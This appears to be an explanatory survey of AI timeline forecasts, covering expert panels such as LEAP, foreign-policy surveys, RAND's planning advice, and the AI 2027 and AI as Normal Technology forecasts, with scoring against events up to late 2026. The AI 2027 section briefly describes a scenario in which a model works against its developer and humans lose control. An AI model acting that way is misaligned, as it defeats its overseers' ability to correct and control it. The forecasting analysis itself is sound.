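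The weak question's criteria are hard to meet for less obvious reasons. It allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly been trained on more. The Loebner Prize stopped after 2019, so someone else has to organize a suitable Turing test. Companies also train their chatbots to say that they are machines, which makes such a test harder to pass. Few laboratories have a commercial reason to spend time on a video game from 1984.

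A system could also pass without being very general. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, points out that the strong definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas. A machine might therefore meet it and still be unable to do most office jobs. Because the definition can err in either direction, someone who wants to know when AI will replace remote workers can't tell whether 2033 is too early or too late.

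Metaculus users also choose to take part, and are probably more interested in AI than most people. The site's record on AI is mixed. On its question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (MMLU), the median forecast for June 2023 was 86.6% and the result was 86.4%, but GPT-4's score had been public since March. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak signs that forecasts leaned toward faster progress, and another that found worse Brier scores on some AI questions than on the site's questions as a whole.

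### Skill or subject knowledge

Subject knowledge helped more on questions about AI. The specialists in the persuasion tournament gave higher chances than the superforecasters did to all four AI results that the institute highlighted, and Steinhardt had ranked the specialists above the superforecasters two years earlier. But the results still badly surprised the specialists, and they had no advantage when the institute counted every subject.

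Steinhardt's own record suggests that forecasting AI well takes practice and feedback as well as knowledge of machine learning. In 2021 he thought the crowd was too optimistic about progress on a benchmark, but the crowd had badly underestimated it. He forecast well in 2022, though he had known as much about machine learning the year before. In between, he had seen a large error and started writing down probabilities with reasons. He had also practiced calibration, which he thinks is why his upper limit for MATH in 2024 was 97.5% when the specialists' was 95%. Two successful forecasts are a small sample, but they fit the result for Metaculus, where people who follow AI closely also get regular feedback on their forecasts.

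Samotsvety had both kinds of experience too, and in January 2023 its members gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The superforecasters in the tournament had said 1% three months earlier. The definitions differ, and ChatGPT came out in between, but neither seems enough to explain such a wide gap between two groups of proven forecasters. Samotsvety's members had spent much more time on AI. They had also chosen to do so, so it is hard to tell how much of their forecast came from what they learned and how much from the beliefs that made them interested in AI.

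Forecasters' accuracy over two or three years may not help much in deciding whose longer-run forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest.

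## Panels of policy experts in 2025 and 2026

Most of the superforecasters and AI specialists in these tournaments did not advise governments. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the persuasion tournament, began putting similar questions to policy experts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Two American foreign policy institutions, the Atlantic Council and the Council on Foreign Relations, also surveyed people who follow AI less closely. The three projects found quite different expectations among policy experts.

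### Who is on the LEAP panel

Murphy and colleagues sought the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, and let invitees recommend others. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three monthly surveys. Based on their current jobs, 119 of them were policy experts, and 75 of those worked at about 17 organizations, including Brookings, RAND, the Carnegie Endowment, Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute. The policy experts are mainly researchers at institutions that already work on AI, not the officials and legislators they advise. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

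The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Most surveys get much less thought. However, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first.

People with ties to effective altruism were more willing to join, making up 14% of the invited experts but 28% of those who took part. Staff of the top AI laboratories were less willing, making up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who took part. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and found that the main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as interest in the subject.

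LEAP found almost no difference between the forecasts of policy experts and AI scientists. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is weak evidence of real disagreement, because many of the 68 forecasts are the same people's answers to closely related questions. With only about 70 to 120 people in each group, the comparisons could also have missed modest differences. But if policy researchers' thinking had been ten or twenty years behind that of computer scientists, the gap should have shown up.

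Experts disagreed widely within each field. Across the questions that allowed a range, 51% of the total variation came from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consults only one policy researcher could therefore hear a very different forecast than another policy researcher would give, and consulting one computer scientist instead wouldn't help much.

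### From the first wave to the eighth

In the first wave, in mid-2025, the institute asked how much AI would have changed society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which compares a technology's effect with that of earlier ones. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

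The institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Because 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, a change in who took part can't explain the results for those two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these average levels for the people who answered twice:

| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
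| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' forecasts rose slightly. Among the people who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. Since nearly as many fell as rose, the news of those nine months can't have seemed decisive to most of them. The superforecasters moved twice as far as the experts, which closed about half the gap between the two groups. Their most common choice for the most likely level changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

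The second reading came before the autumn's mathematical proofs. In the eighth wave, experts as a whole gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The remaining 30% is the chance that AI will be no more important by 2040 than a technology of the decade.

### The 2050 date

In the same wave, the institute asked about AGI, strictly defined as a commercial system that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047, although superforecasters had been much more skeptical than the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament.

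The institute first asked how likely AGI was before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for a date, assuming AGI does arrive by then. If the medians are treated as one person's answers, the overall chance of AGI is 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so 2050 is about seven years too early as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

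The panelists' dates are also partly forecasts of expert opinion, because they were forecasting when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The institute needs a rule like this because nobody is going to test a system in every occupation. But a majority might take years to accept that a system qualifies, or might accept a product that fails in occupations few of them know.

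A similar rule had already caused a mistake. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description when the time came. The average expert answered 23% for rapid, and the institute wrongly reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 25% for rapid if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose that description. Readers objected in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a writer known as titotal explained the error in full, and the institute revised its report. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a single event.

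### Forecasts that have come due

In October 2026, Todd published the most useful comparison of the panel's forecasts with events. He had been a panel member since August 2025, so he was scoring his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and he chose which questions to include. The original LEAP documents support most of his conclusions, though some of the misses look different given what the institute told panelists.

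| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: hard programming problems | On average, well below Todd's own 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
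| Work assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most respondents) | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030 (median expert) | September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was the worst. When the institute surveyed the experts, the best model solved 19% of the problems, and only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. A model reached 90% more than four years before that deadline. The forecast was for the highest score reached by the deadline, so later results cannot make it look better.

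Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, expecting 97% in 2030, but says he expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The institute asked about January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031, not the end of 2026. If 32% was his answer for January 1, 2026, the right comparison is the 40.7% that Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025, and he missed by much less than he reports.

Experts seem to have reasoned well about METR's time horizon, but from an outdated number. The institute told them that the longest 80% time horizon so far was 1.5 hours. Their median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025. But METR didn't publish its figure for the Mythos preview until May 8, three days before the survey closed. That figure was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours,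 though still below the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would reach 3.4 hours after another month and 6.7 hours at the end of December, compared with Todd's forecast of 6.

The forecast for work had a similar flaw with the opposite effect. The institute showed panelists a starting figure of 2% of working hours, taken from an early version of a paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Respondents who said 4% expected the share to double in about a year. A rise from the corrected midpoint to 5.7% is only about 40%, so they seem to have overestimated growth while underestimating the level, though the range is too wide to be sure. Todd counts this as another case of forecasters being too slow, but it supports that view only weakly.

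Revenue reached the superforecasters' figure more than five months earlier than they had forecast. Todd's own forecast may have been too high. He expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

In explaining their Millennium Prize forecasts, experts who gave high probabilities most often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes, and might do it within a year and a half. One skeptic cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems. OpenAI's models solved Navier-Stokes 20 months after Hassabis spoke. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, for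 a Brier score of 0.25 or better. Another quarter had given 10% or less, for a score of 0.81 or worse.

Forecasters who believed company leaders did better in that case, and Todd thinks they usually did. He estimates that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. But that depends on which leaders and statements one picks. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Some panelists cited Musk's long run of missed predictions about self-driving cars as a reason for their caution.

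Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, and the new rate continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that doubles at a steady rate takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as it later takes to go from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees the first gain of two points and expects another two. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterward.

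Because the table was scored early, it overrepresents events that came sooner than expected. One of the experts' bolder forecasts, that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, is still unresolved. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI is strong for mathematics and programming but much weaker for the economy.

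### Later waves

In its fifth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own contest between language models and people. Good Judgment, the company that recruits and ranks superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary had left out the nuance of the full results. A few months later, the institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably drawn level. The experts are compared with superforecasters, who may soon not be the best standard available.

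The ninth wave, which closed on June 10, 2026, covered risk and regulation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models. The forecast is still open, but the order was very close to a step the median expert had thought less likely than not before 2030.

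### Foreign policy experts

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and professional futurists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. About three quarters were over 50. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036. The survey defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task".

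A majority of the Atlantic Council's respondents, and therefore the median one, expected AGI by 2036. LEAP's median expert, surveyed a few months later, gave it less than a 20% chance by then. The definitions don't obviously explain the difference, because the Atlantic Council's "any task" is a demanding standard too, though it set no limit on cost. The format of the questions probably matters more. LEAP's panelists had to read a detailed definition and give a probability and a range of dates, while the Atlantic Council's figure is only the share of respondents who expected AGI, from a survey that also asked many questions about war, trade and alliances.

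The Atlantic Council's respondents may also have tended to expect dramatic change in general. Another 58% majority expected China to be the top economic power by 2036, and more than 40% expected a world war. Two of the council's economic specialists said the China forecast was very likely wrong, and calculated that at 2025 growth rates China's economy wouldn't overtake America's until 2041. So the 2036 date is poor evidence of when AGI will come, but it shows how far opinion in foreign policy circles had moved since 2021, when a national commission called more general AI "decades away".

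The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank whose members include many former officials, surveyed its members and those of partner institutes abroad between April 30 and June 16, 2026, and published the results in July. Of the 362 respondents, 237 completed every section. Among those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 39% rated their familiarity with the technical side of AI as four or five out of five, compared with 73% for international relations.

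CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, did not ask when AGI would arrive. It defined frontier AI as whatever is at the leading edge at the time, so respondents could answer without deciding what AI would be able to do in 2035. The main question about capabilities was how many actors would be able to build frontier AI by then, on a sliding scale from two or three to dozens.

Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% of respondents leaned toward a few actors and 54% toward dozens, and that only 10% chose a point near the middle. CFR suggests that the two camps hold incompatible views of the technology. Few actors will be able to afford frontier models if performance keeps depending on ever larger models and more computing power, but many will if better methods make good models small and cheap.

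That reading is plausible, but CFR didn't ask about scaling, and respondents may have understood "frontier" differently. In the published results, answers differed most clearly by age. Concentration was expected by 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49, 53% of those aged 50 to 64, and 32% of those 65 and older. The data don't show why. Younger respondents may know more about how laboratories train models, or older ones may remember that computers and the internet began with a few institutions and spread.

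Respondents agreed much more about governments. More than 80% expected the world's rules for AI to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% expected regulators and courts to keep pace with the technology. An expert could expect regulators to fall behind under almost any AI timeline. Institutions that need ten years to adapt will fall behind even if AGI is 25 years away, because current systems are already changing faster than that.

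### RAND's advice to plan without a date

One group's median is 2036 or earlier and another's is in the 2050s, so an official can hardly plan around a single year. In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise against trying and recommend that officials treat AGI forecasts as defense planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war without first agreeing on its probability, because the consequences would be so large.

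They propose that agencies write plans for several futures, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years, and decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI that completes several-week software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also time each policy to the evidence it needs. Governments would tighten safety measures in response to new capabilities, adjust help for workers in response to observed job losses, and fund innovation throughout.

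Ten years earlier, the National Science and Technology Council had recommended watching for milestones. Sarma and colleagues add that officials should tie each milestone to a decision, which makes it harder to notice one and do nothing. The weak point of this approach is measurement. For at least part of April 2026, anyone relying on METR's published figures would have thought the longest 80% time horizon was half its actual length. The share of AI research done by AI is even harder to measure, because only the laboratories can measure it well, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share such figures unless their competitors do too.

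They also explain why officials have made little use of forecasts. An official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They want forecasters to ask how the odds change under different choices. LEAP partly did this in its ninth wave by asking experts about risks under slow and rapid progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Governments can learn from this that the speed of progress matters, but not which of their policies would change that speed.

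### Underestimating AI and still expecting AGI in 2050

LEAP's experts forecast progress on FrontierMath years too late, and their median date for AGI is still about 25 years away. That date could be right despite the earlier error, though they may be making the same mistake again.

A person may expect AI to pass every benchmark soon and still doubt that the results show how well it can do a job. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares two well-known forecasters. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, had a median date of around 2031 for human-level AI, while Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress toward it. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's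 benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later.

LEAP's definition also requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, including the hardest one. An expert might divide those occupations into ten groups and give AI a 90% chance of mastering each by 2035. If the groups are independent, the chance of mastering all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. They are surely not independent, since one advance could help with many of them, and this raises the chance from 35% toward 90%. But an expert can still be very optimistic about most office work and think AGI in this sense is unlikely by 2035.

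These arguments make a distant date reasonable at any one time, but they don't justify leaving it unchanged after a run of surprises unless the surprises carry no information about AGI. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance that AI is on a fast path, and puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall chance is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, the same as the panel's. Then a model scores 94% on FrontierMath in 2026, and the expert judges that this was four times as likely on the fast path. The chance of being on that path rises from 25% to 57%, and the chance of AGI by 2039 rises to 33%. The forecast would stay at 20% only if the expert thought the score was equally likely on either path.

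The panel's answers about METR's time horizon are harder to defend. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, in line with a doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027. But their median date for eight hours was 2030, which implies a doubling about every three years after 2026. The median expert gave roughly even odds that progress would slow to a fifth of its recent pace, starting almost immediately. Limits on money, electricity or data might eventually cause such a slowdown, but experts had also expected progress in mathematics to be slower than it was. The superforecasters chose 2028, which requires a much milder slowdown.

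Nobody can yet say whether panelists have kept their AGI dates despite the evidence. The impact scale was the first question the institute repeated, and the 2050 date comes from a survey that closed in May 2026, four months before FrontierMath reached 94% and OpenAI's models solved Navier-Stokes. If the institute asks again and the median is still 2050, the experts who saw a 20% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by 2030 will need a good reason to think that the solution has no bearing on other intellectual work.

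## Two forecasts of April 2025: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two months before LEAP's first survey, two small teams published opposing forecasts about AI, and both found large audiences. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which one company's machines surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Twelve days later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and predicted that it would change society over decades.

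### The scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models primarily to do AI research, so each model helps build the next. AI 2027 measures this help with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

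| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI speeds up research, mainly by writing code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | A model is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job faster and cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all cognitive research tasks | 25 |
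| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | — |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | — |

In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 top coders working at 30 times human speed in March 2027, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. This is because research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill known as research taste, and waiting for the results. The speedup increases steeply once the models acquire research taste as well.

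The multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. The rest comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1).

In September 2027 the company finds signs that its newest model is working against it. AI 2027 has two endings from there. People keep control if the company slows down, and lose it if the company races on.

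### Where the dates came from

AI 2027 estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, which since 2024 had been doubling about every four months instead of every seven. It then added time for the ways real work is harder than METR's tasks. It also predicted that the doublings would probably keep getting faster. On that path, AI would reach 80% reliability by March 2027 on software tasks that take people years.

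That last assumption matters a lot. Suppose the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every four months. After 40 months it has doubled ten times and reached 256 hours, or about six working weeks. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. The time horizon would then become infinite within those same 40 months, even if it started at 15 seconds.

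Critics objected in 2025 that a forecast built this way depends too little on what AI can do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues in response that the trend has to bend upward eventually, because a machine that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. That is a good reason to expect a bend, but it doesn't show that the bend will come within three years.

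For each step after the superhuman coder, AI 2027 estimated how long people alone would need and divided by the expected speed-up from AI. If people would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and AI speeds up the work tenfold on average, the step takes about five months, as it does in the scenario. Nobody has data on such a step, so both numbers are informed guesses. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

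### The scenario's date and the authors' dates

The authors thought superintelligence would probably not arrive as early as 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander's announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated."

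The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' mode, the single year in which they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029 has a mode of 2027 but doesn't reach even odds until 2029. A story needs one sequence of events, so the most likely year was a reasonable choice. But many people remember only the title, and its authors thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

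### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a better model changes little until people have built products on it, learned to use them, and rearranged their work around them. Narayanan's slides for the paper give an example of each of the four stages: language models (the method), an AI code editor (the product), people making simple apps for themselves (early adoption), and software tailored to each user (adaptation). Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that AI research will stall, but they argue that each stage has its own speed limits and that speeding up the first doesn't remove the limits on the rest.

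The main historical example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about 40 years later, after firms had put a motor on each machine, redesigned the building around the flow of work, and trained people to run it.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts the longest delays in adoption where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals that have seen this will want years of evidence before they trust the next program, however good it is.

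Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the tests that most forecasts rely on. They think AI benchmarks have little construct validity as tests of economic usefulness, meaning that the benchmarks don't measure it well. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. The parts of a job that are easiest to turn into a test tend to be the easiest for AI. Early adoption figures didn't impress them either. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

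One weakness of the comparison with factories is that a firm that wanted electric motors had to buy them and rebuild, whereas a firm that wants a better language model can often switch the same day, on the computers it already has. AI can also help with its own adoption, for example by rewriting old software. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that rules, liability and habits cause most of the delay, which is convincing for hospitals but less so for software companies.

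### Later dates during 2025

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two forecasters' medians for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about 1.5 years that the forecasters reported that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
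|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Two models gave 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coders; Lifland allowed for errors in them |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; a trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
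| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; strong new coding models |

In METR's trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The corrections followed outside criticism of the timelines model. In July 2025, the AI Futures Project moved the model's median 1.5 years later but still considered superhuman coders in 2027 a serious possibility. In December, it replaced a graph that showed a trajectory the model didn't produce.

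Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. Several compared the scenario's mode with his new median, which made the change look larger than it was. His median had moved by about two and a half years.

The new model came out on December 31, 2025. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Most of this change came from modeling more carefully how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and events during 2025 contributed less. The largest revision of that year therefore mainly corrected a modeling error, and the authors could have made that correction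 in April.

The new model's forecast was still sensitive to its parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that the model had 33 of them. Changing the one that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon.

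### Earlier dates during 2026

On April 2, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now estimated from METR's data that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

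In a simple calculation, these changes bring the forecast forward by about two years. A time horizon of three working years (about 6,000 hours) is 12 doublings from METR's figure of 1.5 hours at the time, which takes five and a half years at the old rate. One working year is 10.4 doublings away, which takes about three and a half years at the new rate. The forecasting model gives earlier dates because it lets the doublings speed up. About six months of the change comes from the lower requirement, which was a judgment about one impressive AI model. The rest comes from the faster doubling time, which was based on measurements.

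By August the authors agreed that time horizons had serious weaknesses as a basis for the forecast, including the one METR had identified. On August 16, the AI Futures Project added two methods, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. He expected the part above 1 to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

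The starting value is the main uncertainty. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on METR's research, was 1.04, which would push it back to 2030. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favored values that confirmed their views.

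### The November forecast

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

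Their main reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. Their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched the new estimate had a median of February 2027.

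A change this large is justified if the estimate is right, but the estimate is very uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. By the same formula, AI's contribution could be anything from 1.2 to 2.4. If algorithms account for half of progress, as in the scenario, that range corresponds to multipliers from about 1.5 to 3.8. The scenario reached 1.5 in early 2026 and 3.8 around March 2027. Lifland and colleagues think AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario. But the central figure of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4, which the scenario reached around the start of 2027, so by this cruder comparison the lead is closer to two months.

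Lifland and colleagues moved their dates later through 2025 and earlier through 2026, so their revisions don't show the steady drift in one direction that would suggest slow updating. They may be reacting too strongly to new evidence. If a forecaster's expected date for a machine that replaces all AI researchers moves more than a year within three months, either the new evidence was very strong or the forecaster's model was unreliable. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong. They published their reasons, parameters and errors with each revision, which almost no other forecasters in this history have done.

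### Capabilities and revenue

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The August update raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. In the scenario, OpenBrain has an automated coder in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive after 28 months, in August 2027.

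Part of the improvement came from the August estimate leaving out the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which included one of the scenario's clearest misses. AI 2027 predicted that AI would fix 85% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

Other forecasts of test results were close. For early 2026, the scenario predicted scores of 80% on the computer tasks of OSWorld, 85% on the hacking contests of Cybench, and 1.3 on the research tasks of RE-Bench. The best results at the end of 2025 were 72.6%, 82% and 1.13. The time horizon forecast may prove less accurate. On a typical path at the scenario's speed, the horizon at 80% reliability reaches three working weeks by the end of 2026. To get there from METR's May figure of 3 hours 6 minutes, the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months, or about once every six weeks.

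Revenue grew even faster than in the scenario. Todd compares the $38 billion a year that the scenario's leading company earns in September 2026 with Anthropic's actual rate of about $65 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't forecast revenue, but this figure fits their argument least well, because customers don't spend that much on a technology they are slow to adopt. Still, the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning by July is only roughly 0.3% of US output.

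The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. In it, China's leaders merge the country's AI laboratories into one national project in mid-2026, but its authors found no sign of this. They say their biggest error was their forecast of how many people would name AI as a top public concern. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor thought its technical predictions were "eerily accurate" and its social ones mostly wrong, and they report that Kokotajlo conceded this.

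### Adoption, productivity and jobs

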